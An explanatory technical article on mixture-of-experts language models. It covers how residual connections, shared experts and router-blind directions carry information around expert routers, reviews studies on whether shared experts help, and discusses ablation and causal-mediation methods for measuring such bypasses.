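# Residual connections and shared experts as bypasses around gated modules

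## What is a gated module, and what can pass around it?

A gated module is a part of a neural network controlled by a gate, a small calculation on the current input that switches the module on or off or scales its output. The best-known examples are the experts in mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models. Many layers of these models contain dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and only a few run for any given word. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) report in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard all used this design.

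Anyone who holds a model's weights can log which experts ran for which word, and researchers study these logs for clues to what the model is doing. But information also reaches later layers through bypasses, which are paths where the gate makes no selection. The more a model's behaviour depends on bypasses, the less of it researchers can explain from these logs.

### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that same vector:

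x + F(x)

Here x is the incoming vector and F is everything the layer computes. The path that carries x unchanged to the addition is called the skip connection, or residual connection. Every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which the layers communicate and in which no computation happens. The vector after the last layer is the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and the output of every layer.

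Whatever a layer writes into the stream therefore stays there until a later layer removes it. The stream also gives every transformer a direct path from the embedding to the final prediction that skips every layer. On its own, this path can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it is still useful in larger models for pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that don't follow from general rules of grammar.

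Most models also rescale the vector before a layer works on it, a step known as normalisation. In the usual arrangement, described in *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), this rescaling is part of F. A few models, including OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise after the computation instead, but Raschka notes in his comparison of model architectures (2026) that the step is still inside the branch. The skip connection therefore carries x unchanged in both arrangements.

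### The MoE block

A transformer block makes two additions of this kind. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network with an MoE block in some or most of its layers.

The router, which is the gate here, has one list of weights for each expert. It scores each expert by multiplying that expert's weights entry by entry with u, the vector that enters the MoE block, and summing the products. This calculation is linear, so the router cannot combine features of u nonlinearly before scoring. A fixed function then maps the scores to a convenient range. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number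 between zero and one.

The router selects the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection), and only those run. Each selected expert has a gate weight, the number that multiplies its output. All other experts have a gate weight of zero. In DeepSeekMoE, a selected expert's gate weight is its softmax share. In DeepSeek-V3, it is the expert's score divided by the sum of the selected experts' scores.

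Many models add one or more shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects and which developers include to hold knowledge that most tokens need. The experts that do wait for selection are the routed experts. With both kinds in place, the full update is

h = u + Σᵢ Sᵢ(u) + Σⱼ gⱼ Eⱼ(u)

where h is the vector that leaves the block, Sᵢ(u) is the output of shared expert i, Eⱼ(u) is the output of routed expert j, and gⱼ is the gate weight of routed expert j. The first term is the input carried over by the skip connection. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) gives the same three-term equation. For a sense of scale, each MoE block of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, of which eight run per token beside one shared expert, and by Raschka's account 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters take part in any one step.

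A routing record lists the selected experts for each token and layer, preferably with their gate weights. In the equation, it covers only the gⱼ. It omits the carried-over u, the outputs of the shared experts, and the outputs Eⱼ(u) of the selected experts. The last omission is easy to overlook because the record lists those experts.

Papers define "layer output" differently. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes only the shared and routed terms, not u. A percentage of that output can't be compared directly with a percentage of the residual stream, which is a different quantity and may be much larger.

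Training runs slowly if some experts get far more tokens than others, so DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score before picking the top ones. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The gate weight still comes from the original score. An expert can therefore be selected partly because it had spare capacity during training, while its gate weight reflects only how well it matched the token compared with the other selected experts.

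### When is a gate legible?

Most studies count how often each expert runs. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) does this for tokens of each language at each layer, then compares the distributions between languages. Using similar records, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that routing for other languages differs from routing for English much more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. The pattern is clearest in Alibaba's Qwen3 and mostly absent in OLMoE, a small open model that handles languages other than English poorly. The paper tentatively suggests that routing in the middle layers depends on meaning rather than vocabulary.

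Such a reading treats the gate as legible, which means that people can record its decisions and interpret them in a way that predicts what the model does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few blocks use a fixed hash function to pick experts from the token's ID number. These decisions are easy to record and decode, but they depend only on the token, so a word gets the same experts in a love letter and in a tax form. Recording them therefore doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from the input alone.

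The question is open for learned routers. Ye and colleagues argue that single experts serve unrelated concepts and that meaning appears only in the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer. They plotted 500 routing paths of the colon token through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths separate visibly according to whether the colon marks a type in Python code, introduces a list or explanation, or stands between hours and minutes. This is decent evidence that routing reflects a token's function as well as its identity, but a plot of paths cannot show whether the model's output depends on the routing.

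### Four ways past the router

A bypass is any path by which information affects later layers without being selected by the gate under study. A path with its own gate can therefore still bypass the router.

The skip connection is the simplest bypass. It carries all of u to the next layer regardless of which experts run, or whether any do. Some recent models no longer use plain addition. DeepSeek-V4, for example, widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them with learned weights, some of which depend on the input. Its update is BX + C F(AX), where X holds the parallel streams, A combines them into the input of the layer F, B mixes them on the way past the layer, and C distributes the layer's output among them. The developers restrict B to non-negative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal.

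Another replacement, Attention Residuals, makes each layer's input a weighted average of the embedding and earlier layers' outputs, using weights the network computes for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups layers in blocks of eight and averages over the blocks. These weights are gates of a kind, and one could record them too. But the expert router does not set them, so a record of expert choices does not capture this path, just as it did not capture the original residual connection.

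Shared experts are a bypass by design, since Dai and colleagues assign every token to them regardless of the router. Unlike the skip connection, they perform real computation, and because they sit in the same block as the routed experts, their effect is easy to attribute to the router by mistake. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) compares seven models, of which two have a shared path that is always on, one (Qwen1.5-MoE) has a shared path with an input-dependent gate, and four have no shared path. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared path's strength varies from token to token, but the choice of routed experts does not determine it.

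Information can also pass through the parts of the network that are not MoE blocks. Attention runs in every layer of a standard transformer and moves information from one token's residual stream into another's, so a fact that entered the model at an early word can turn up at a later one without any router having selected it. Interpreters do study the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from each other token, but these weights don't record the router's choices. Many MoE models also keep some ordinary feed-forward layers, called dense because all their parameters always run. According to Raschka, DeepSeek-V3 uses them in its first three layers and Meta's Llama 4 uses them in every other layer.

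The remaining bypass is harder to see because it goes through the gated module itself. The router's scores depend on only part of u. Let R be the matrix of router weights, one row per expert, so that the scores are Ru. Ye and colleagues split the vector into two parts at right angles to each other,

u = v + b

where v is the router-visible part, the projection of u onto the directions that the rows of R span, and b is the router-blind remainder. By construction Rb = 0. Someone could change b in any way at all, within that remainder, and every score would stay the same. This is linear algebra and needs no experiment.

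The remainder has many dimensions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a token's vector has 2,048 dimensions and each router has 128 experts, so the scores can depend on at most 128 directions, and at least 1,920 have no effect on them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the scores can depend on at most 32 of 2,880 directions. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that these maximums fall by one if we count only directions that move scores relative to one another, since raising all experts' scores by the same amount changes neither a softmax nor a top-k selection. (With DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid scores, a common shift can still alter the gate weights.) The number of directions doesn't measure how much signal lies along them.

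The selected expert, however, receives all of u. Its output is Eⱼ(v + b), which can depend on b in any way the expert has learned. If two tokens have the same v but different b, the router picks the same experts for both, with the same gate weights. Their entries in the routing record are identical, but the experts may add quite different outputs to the residual stream. The gate controls whether an expert runs and how strongly its output counts. The record captures both, but it doesn't show what the expert did with b, which the router had no access to.

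Even the visible part is recorded only coarsely, because top-k selection reduces it to a few expert numbers and weights. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* how much detail an expert's number can leave out. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of routed-expert neurons that contributed most on text from fields such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same field shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different fields.

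Some of that agreement arises because text from one field goes to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the expected overlap if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, drawn at random. In each model, the actual same-field overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average. They also found neurons for different fields in the same experts, so an expert's number in the record doesn't identify which of its neurons contributed, or fully identify what kind of work the expert did.

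### One colon at one layer

Suppose a model with a shared expert is processing a colon between a variable's name and its type in a line of code. The vector that reaches the MoE block in a middle layer carries the token's identity, its position in the line, and information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens, including the variable's name. The router scores the experts using only the directions it can read. If those directions capture the colon's role but not the variable's name, the router picks the few experts that usually run for such colons, and a researcher reading the log would have good reason to label the decision "type annotation".

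The next layer receives more information than the label covers. It receives the full old vector, including the name, and the shared expert's output, which would have been the same under any routing decision at this layer. The selected experts processed the whole vector and may have used the name to narrow down the likely type, and the next layer receives their outputs too. Attention in later layers can then pass any of this information to the tokens that follow. If the model then predicts the right type, the log correctly shows that a type was due, but not where the model got the right one.

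### What a routing record can explain

A routing record explains a model's behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depends on the routing. A record can predict behaviour well without explaining it. If the router's choices correlate with information that travels through a bypass, an interpreter will find a strong correlation between the chosen experts and the output, even though forcing the token through other experts might change the output very little.

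Caruzzo and colleagues ran each of their seven models twice on the same question, once with a worked example in the prompt and once without. The same token often went to different experts in the two runs. They then split the change in the routed experts' combined output into a part due to the change in gate weights and a part due to the change in the content the experts received. The content part was larger in every model, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.1. They conclude that a change in routing is not, by itself, evidence that routing influences behaviour. They also say that routing can matter, and that one has to check whether it does.

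Checking requires distinguishing three quantities. Size is how large a signal is, usually measured as the length of the vector a path contributes relative to the length of some other vector. Causal effect is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the signal. Readability is how well a person can state what the signal means, in a way that remains accurate on new inputs.

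Size, effect on the output and readability are separate properties, and none can safely be inferred from another, though people often do so. A large vector may have no effect if later layers don't use its directions or if one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel vectors in this way, apparently to free up space in the stream. A small vector may decide between two next words that are almost equally likely. In the three models where Caruzzo and colleagues tested the effect on outputs, the ranking by size of the routing change did not match the ranking by effect. Readability is independent of both size and effect. The hash-routed blocks of DeepSeek-V4 have readable gates whatever their experts contribute, and a shared expert could do much of a layer's useful computation in a form that nobody can describe.

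## Why do models have shared experts, and which ones use them?

Deep networks are very hard to train without skip connections, so nearly all have them. Training adjusts each layer using a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if that layer's output changed slightly. The gradient is computed from the last layer backwards. Without skip connections, each layer multiplies the gradient by J, the rate at which F(x) changes with x. These factors compound, so if every layer shrank the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.2% of it would remain after 60 layers.

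With a skip connection, a layer outputs x + F(x), so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of F. The product (I + J₁)(I + J₂)(I + J₃)… expands to include the term I, so every layer receives the final gradient directly, along with versions that other layers have altered. Adding layers is also safer, because a layer whose F outputs zero passes its input on unchanged. Some recent models put gates on the skip connection, but they keep the connection.

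Shared experts are optional. Several leading developers leave them out, and researchers who have trained models both ways disagree about whether they help.

### The case for storing common knowledge once

Many earlier MoE language models had only routed experts. Switch Transformer sent each token to one expert, and GShard sent each token to two. Dai and colleagues argue that such designs waste parameters, because tokens sent to different experts may require the same knowledge, such as basic grammar. Each routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so several experts end up learning the same things separately. A shared expert receives every token, so it could store this knowledge once and leave the routed experts free to specialise.

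In DeepSeekMoE, Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of shared experts to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who arrived at it for engineering reasons. DeepSeekMoE turned it into a method for making experts specialise. It also split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, which keeps the amount of computation the same but gives the router far more combinations to choose from. With 16 experts of which two run, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion sets.

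A shared expert runs on every token, so if a developer keeps the amount of computation fixed, each shared expert takes the place of one routed expert of the same size that would otherwise have run. Adding a shared expert therefore helps only if it improves the model more than letting the router choose one more expert would.

Dai and colleagues tested this on models with about 2 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active for each token, trained on 100 billion tokens. They took a GShard-style model with 16 experts and made one of them shared, without changing the total or active parameter count. Scores rose on most benchmarks. They then split the experts more finely, but kept a shared expert in each of these models. With 64 experts in total, models with one, two and four shared experts had losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text), so the number of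 shared experts made almost no difference. This comparison included no 64-expert model without a shared expert, so the evidence for having one comes from the 16-expert model. Disabling the shared expert in a finished model seriously harmed its performance, but this shows only that the model had come to depend on it.

### Do models train better with a shared expert?

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared a model that ran four of 32 routed experts with one that ran three of 31 routed experts plus a shared expert. Both had the same total parameters, active parameters and computation. The shared-expert model performed similarly but slightly worse, so the final OLMoE has no shared expert.

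They attribute this to the flexibility lost by sharing an expert. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, but sharing one leaves only 4,495 ways to choose the other three from 31, almost 90% fewer.

Making one expert shared does reduce the number of possible expert combinations, but that doesn't explain much. If k of n experts run and one of them becomes shared, the fraction of combinations left is k/n. In OLMoE that is 4/32, or one eighth. In DeepSeekMoE's coarse model it was 2/16, also one eighth, yet the scores rose. In OLMoE's experiment on expert size, going from 32 experts to 64 smaller ones multiplied the number of combinations by more than 100,000, but brought gains of only 1–2% on downstream tasks. An eightfold reduction should therefore have very little effect.

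Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that training makes it hard for a model to develop a shared expert of its own. Most MoE models train with a load-balancing loss, which penalizes sending too many tokens to the same experts. Sending every token to one routed expert would increase this loss, even if that expert were useful for all of them. The researchers see merit in experts that run often or always, but would prefer the model to learn which ones these should be.

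Two larger studies in 2025 favoured shared experts. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, the Chinese company that develops the Ling models. To study sharing, they replaced routed experts with shared ones, from none up to 83% of the experts running, while holding fixed the computation per token and both the number and proportion of experts that run. They also set the learning rate and batch size to suit each training budget, so a design was less likely to do worse just because of poor settings.

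The loss followed a U-shaped curve. It was usually higher with no shared experts than with a few, and it was also higher when most of the running experts were shared. The best share was 16.7% of the running experts for training budgets up to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 8.3% for larger ones. Commercial training runs usually exceed that budget, so Tian and colleagues recommend the smallest share above zero, which is one shared expert. But the best share fell as budgets grew, and the experiments stopped at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so they can't show that it stays above zero in much larger runs.

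Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, go further and call shared experts essential. Their team, mostly at Tencent, ran 446 experiments with models of 133 million to 3.4 billion parameters and 10 to 50 billion training tokens. In the experiments on sharing, they varied only S, the shared fraction of the running experts, from 0 to 0.7. They modelled its effect on the loss as a parabola,

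mS² + nS

where m and n are constants fitted to the results. The minimum is at S = −n/2m, or about 0.31. Anything between 0.13 and 0.31 comes within 0.001 of the lowest loss in most common designs, so with seven experts running they suggest one or two shared ones.

These numbers also give an estimate of how much a model loses by having no shared expert. The parabola rises by less than 0.001 between 0.31 and 0.13, so it rises by less than 0.003 between 0.31 and zero. That is about half the average error of the full formula's predictions (0.0059). Yet Zhao and colleagues report that models with shared experts significantly outperformed models without them. Either the real curve is steeper near zero than their formula allows, or the advantage is consistent but tiny.

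Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments in *Slicing and Dicing*, with over 2,000 training runs and models of up to 6.6 billion parameters. They held the number of active feed-forward parameters constant, gave the shared expert an eighth, a quarter or half of these parameters, and varied the size and number of the routed experts. Models with a shared expert did about as well as those without, or slightly worse. Five training runs with different random seeds gave almost identical losses, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The paper describes the result inconsistently, as a "small" effect in the abstract and as one that "consistently hurt" in the introduction.

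Li, Rothermel and colleagues saw no benefit from shared experts, and they suggest two reasons why others did. First, Tian and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and tied the size of experts to their number. Li, Rothermel and colleagues varied size and number separately and found that much coarser experts worked best. Second, they suspect that Zhao and colleagues' formula, which has many adjustable constants, fits one range of models too closely to hold elsewhere. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the second concerns the formula more than the direct comparisons behind it.

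Model size doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. The models in *Slicing and Dicing* had at most 300 million active parameters, but Tian and colleagues found that smaller budgets favour more sharing, so small models should have shown the benefit most clearly. The amount of sharing doesn't explain it either, because sharing a quarter of the active parameters is well within the range Zhao and colleagues recommend.

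Differences in training length might explain why studies disagree about the effect of shared experts. Zhao and colleagues say that noise easily obscured the effect of sharing when models and datasets were small, and even their smallest datasets had 10 billion tokens. Li, Rothermel and colleagues used about 20 tokens per active parameter, or roughly 6 billion for their largest models. Tian and colleagues trained each model on over three times the optimal number of tokens under their formula. Repeating the *Slicing and Dicing* comparisons with longer training would test this explanation.

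The studies disagree more about whether shared experts help or hurt than about the size of the effect. Tian and colleagues conclude that shared experts affect efficiency much less than the proportion of experts that run does. If that also holds for models far larger than those studied, a developer who wanted all expert use to go through the router could drop the shared expert with little loss of efficiency.

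### When sharing should help in theory

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, work out the conditions under which storing common knowledge once would pay off. They suppose that a fixed router divides all inputs into two regions and sends each region to one expert. The function that the model should learn is

f(x) = S(x) + Rⱼ(x)

where S is a part common to both regions and Rⱼ is specific to region j. With a shared expert for S, routed expert j has only Rⱼ left to learn. Without one, it has to learn the whole sum.

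Both designs can represent f equally well if the routed experts are flexible enough, but they differ in how well they learn it from limited data. If each region holds half of the data, the design without a shared expert has to learn S twice, each time from half the examples, while a shared expert can learn it once from all of them. He et al. add the condition that sharing helps when the common part suits the shared expert's way of learning better than the routed experts', even if the common part isn't simpler in itself.

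It is unclear whether language models meet this condition. Their shared and routed experts are usually the same kind of network and train together in the same way. With trillions of training tokens, each routed expert may also get enough examples to learn the common part well, so the saving may be small. The argument also assumes the router's regions are fixed, whereas a real router changes while the experts learn. It is a good reason to think sharing could help, but it can't settle the experimental dispute.

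The split between S and Rⱼ in the equation is not unique. Adding any function to S and subtracting it from both R₁ and R₂ leaves f unchanged, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the shared expert holds exactly the common knowledge. Developers may intend it to, but anyone who describes a trained shared expert that way needs to check.

### Which models have them

Developers are as divided over shared experts as the research is. Alibaba removed the shared expert in Qwen3 in April 2025 and brought it back in Qwen3-Next that September. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in between, have none. The table lists these models, DeepSeek-V3 and some newer ones. The 2026 rows follow Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a secondary source.

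| Model | Date | Routed experts run per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 8 of 256 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 8 of 128 | None |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 4 of 32 | None |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | 10 of 512 | 1 |
| MiMo, 309 billion parameters | September 2026 | 8 of 256 | None |
| MiMo, 1.02 trillion parameters | September 2026 | 8 of 384 | None |
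| Meta, 816 billion parameters | October 2026 | 8 of 256 | None |
| Successor to MiniMax M3 | October 2026 | 4 of 128 | 1 |
| Successor to Kimi K3 | November 2026 | 16 of 896 | 2 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 10 of 512 | 1 |
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 8 of 256 | 1 |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

Most recent MoE releases use shared experts. Of the 15 models dated September to November 2026 for which Raschka states whether there is a shared expert, 11 have at least one. Developers also tend to follow their own research. For example, Tencent's Hy4 and a 560-billion-parameter model that extends Ant Group's Ling 3.0 Flash each have one shared expert.

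Shared experts have a further role in some newer designs, where they process each token's full vector while the routed experts receive a compressed version to reduce computation. In an NVIDIA model built on Nemotron 3 Super, each token goes to 22 of 512 routed experts, which work on 1,024 dimensions, while the shared expert works on all 4,096. Marin's base model runs eight routed experts at half width and two shared ones at full width. In Olala v1.0 Mini, a much smaller model, the router receives all 1,536 dimensions, but the experts it selects receive only 384.

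In these models, the shared expert may process information that never reaches a routed expert in that layer. This makes it a more important bypass than in DeepSeekMoE, where both kinds of expert receive the same vector. Comparisons of shared and routed experts of the same type, such as OLMoE's, therefore don't show what would happen if a developer removed the shared expert from these newer designs.

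For most closed models, outsiders can't tell whether there are shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's Gemini 1.5 was an MoE model and that GPT-4 reportedly was too, but companies rarely publish how the experts are arranged.

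## How can the computation that passes around a gate be measured?

A model's design shows which bypasses it has, but not how much its output depends on them. Researchers estimate that dependence using several methods, which can produce very different results for the same layer.

Suppose an MoE block works on vectors of three numbers, without normalisation. The skip connection carries (10, 0, 0), the shared expert adds (0, 2, 0.5) and the routed experts add (0, 0, 1), so the block outputs (10, 2, 1.5). The model answers "yes" if the third number, the answer score, is above zero and "no" if it is below. Here the score is 1.5, so the model answers "yes".

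### Size and contribution to the score

The routed output has a length of 1 and the residual stream a length of 10, so their norm ratio, the usual measure of size, is 10%. The shared output's ratio is about 21%. The block share, which counts both outputs together, is 25%. This is less than the sum of the two ratios, 31%, because the two outputs point in different directions.

Computing norm ratios takes only an ordinary run of the model, but they don't account for direction. In the example, the skip connection carries by far the longest of the three vectors but contributes nothing to the score. Two thirds of the score comes from the routed output, which is the shortest.

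The next layer may also remove part of a large output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, so if both outputs were equally long, the second would remove about a fifth of the first. A norm ratio measured at one layer includes the part that the next layer removes.

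Linear contribution accounts for direction. It is a path's output multiplied by the weights that turn the final vector into a score. In the example, this gives 1.0 for the routed experts, 0.5 for the shared expert and 0 for the skip connection. Real models first normalise the final vector, dividing it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) held this factor at its value from the ordinary run, so the contributions of all components add up to the model's actual score for a word.

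This measure leaves out everything that later layers do with an output. For example, the 2 in the shared expert's output adds nothing to the measure, even if a later layer would use it to determine the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of their model made almost no linear contribution, although removing them had large effects.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used linear contributions to check labels for single experts in OLMoE. For each of 30 experts, the researchers wrote prompts that should activate it and chose a word it should then promote. In most cases the expert was the top contributor to that word or among the top eight in its layer. The paper treats this as causal evidence, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the rest contribute zero, so any expert that runs and contributes positively to the word is in the top eight. The results are better evidence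 that the labels describe when an expert runs than that the model's output depends on it.

### Removing the routed output

Ablation tests how much a model's output depends on a component by changing the model. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. In the example, this lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, but the answer stays "yes".

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs. If the routed experts' average were (0, 0, 0.8), the score would fall only to 1.3. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, so the result depends on which input the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues drew 15 alternatives for each prompt because single draws were noisy.

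*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant. If a shared expert adds much the same vector to every token, mean ablation will therefore show almost no effect, even if the model can't work without that vector. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence, but it has other problems.

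### Do usage statistics predict an expert's importance?

Ablating experts one by one is slow, so developers who want to shrink an MoE model often rank its experts by statistics from ordinary runs and remove the lowest-ranked. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether such statistics predict the effect of ablating an expert. They studied OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and used four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average gate weight when it does, the size of its activations and how much they vary.

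They tested each statistic at five layers of each model, for 60 tests in total. In each test, at 200 token positions, they zeroed the running expert that ranked highest on the statistic and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, then did the same with the lowest-ranked running expert. If the statistic tracked importance, zeroing the higher-ranked expert would tend to worsen the prediction more.

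None of the 60 tests met their criteria. The average difference in harm was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign changed from layer to layer. They also ranked experts by their gate weight on the token in question, which a detailed routing record contains. Among the layers they tested in all the models, this worked only at OLMoE's last layer, where the difference was 0.231 standard deviations.

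Engmann and colleagues overstate the OLMoE result when they present it as proof that their method could detect a real effect. They required two significance tests to agree, and they dismissed a difference of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE because the second test gave p = 0.036. For the OLMoE result, the second test gave p = 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01, so that result fails by the same rule. The study still gives good reason not to infer an expert's importance for a token from how often it runs, though each estimate has a margin of about 0.14 either way, so small effects remain possible.

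In a further experiment, they removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE runs for a token at one layer, starting with the highest gate weight. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, the loss rose by at most 0.083 on average, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the correct next token. At the last layer it rose by 0.431, or a 35% fall in that probability. OLMoE has no shared expert, so at the earlier layers the skip connection, the one remaining expert and the rest of the network were nearly enough to keep the loss unchanged. The routed experts in the other layers ran as usual, so this doesn't mean the model could do without routed experts altogether.

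Averages hide the tokens for which experts matter most. Even at the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, but for one position in twenty it was 2.6 or more, which means the token's probability fell by over 90%. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that zeroing a single expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

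Engmann and colleagues found that the size of the effect of removing an expert doesn't alone explain why OLMoE's last layer stood out. Removing one expert changed the residual stream about 41 times as much at that layer as at the first. Qwen1.5-MoE had a similar increase, of about 38 times, but its gate weights did not predict which experts mattered at any tested layer.

### Replacing the router's choice

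Removing the routed output doesn't show what would have happened if the router had chosen differently. Suppose another expert would have output (0, 0, −1) in the example. Swapping in that output lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no". Zero ablation left the answer at "yes", so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the routed experts didn't affect the decision.

A researcher can also replace the router's choice with a random one, keeping the number of experts the same. This tests how much the model gains from matching experts to tokens. If nearly every expert would have output about (0, 0, 1), random routing would change very little, even though the routed output supplies most of the score. A small effect therefore shows that the choice of expert matters little, but the model may still need the routed experts. The choice did matter in *Self-Routing* (2026), where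 random routing performed substantially worse than routing based on the token's content.

The router doesn't always choose the best set of experts available. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choice with other sets of experts that required the same computation. On tokens where the model was unsure, it consistently found sets that gave a lower loss. Swapping experts can therefore lower the loss as well as raise it, and these changes may cancel out in an average. Researchers who want to know whether routing affects the output should report the average absolute change in loss as well as the average change.

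### Effects through the gate and around it

Measuring what passes around the gate requires changing the gated module's input while holding its contribution fixed. Patching makes this possible by copying internal values from one run into another. Ablations and swaps instead change the module's contribution and leave its input unchanged.

Take two inputs, x and x′, such as two questions that differ in one word. Let M(x) be the gated module's contribution on input x, and let Y(x, M(x)) be the resulting answer score. Then

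effect around the gate = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

effect through the gate = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

A researcher can measure the effect around the gate by running the model on x′ while replacing the module's contribution with the one it made on x. Swapping x and x′ in this procedure measures the effect through the gate.

These are the natural direct and natural indirect effects that Judea Pearl defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied them to language models in a study of gender bias. The term "direct effect" can be confusing because McGrath and colleagues use it for a component's influence on the output that doesn't pass through later layers. Here, it means the influence that doesn't pass through the component.

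The separate effects of the bypasses and the routed experts need not add up to the total effect. They do add up if, in the example, the bypasses contribute 0.5 to the score on x and −1.5 on x′, while the routed experts contribute 1 on x and −1 on x′. Switching either contribution alone to its value on x′ lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5, an effect of −2. Switching both lowers it to −2.5, an effect of −4.

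Now suppose a later layer turns any negative score into zero. All three changes then lower the score from 1.5 to 0, so the effect around the gate, the effect through it, and the total effect are all −1.5. Each path on its own appears to account for the whole effect.

The effects through and around the gate always add up to the total if the effect through the gate is measured with the bypasses already set to x′, as Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)). But in the example, this makes the effect through the gate zero and attributes the whole effect to the bypasses, whereas changing the gated module first attributes it all to the gate. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the usual definitions are guaranteed to add up only in linear models. Researchers who claim that "60% of the effect passes around the gate" therefore need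 to specify how they handled the interaction.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this interaction grows with the distance between the original and the pasted values. It is negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between them. So patching between two similar inputs is safer than patching between unrelated ones, but the results then apply only to small changes.

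The result also depends on what M includes. If M is the routed experts' combined output, everything those experts compute counts as passing through the gate, including what they compute from the router-blind part of the vector. If M is only the list of selected experts and their gate weights, the content that reaches the experts counts as passing around the gate. The narrower choice fits the definition of a bypass better, and Caruzzo and colleagues make the same distinction when they split a routing change into a gate part and a content part. For models that predict named concepts first, researchers can also measure how much information reaches the final answer without passing through those concepts.

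### Values the model never met in training

Every intervention puts the model in a state that training may not have prepared it for. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or push later layers into states that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want to measure only the harm from deletion.

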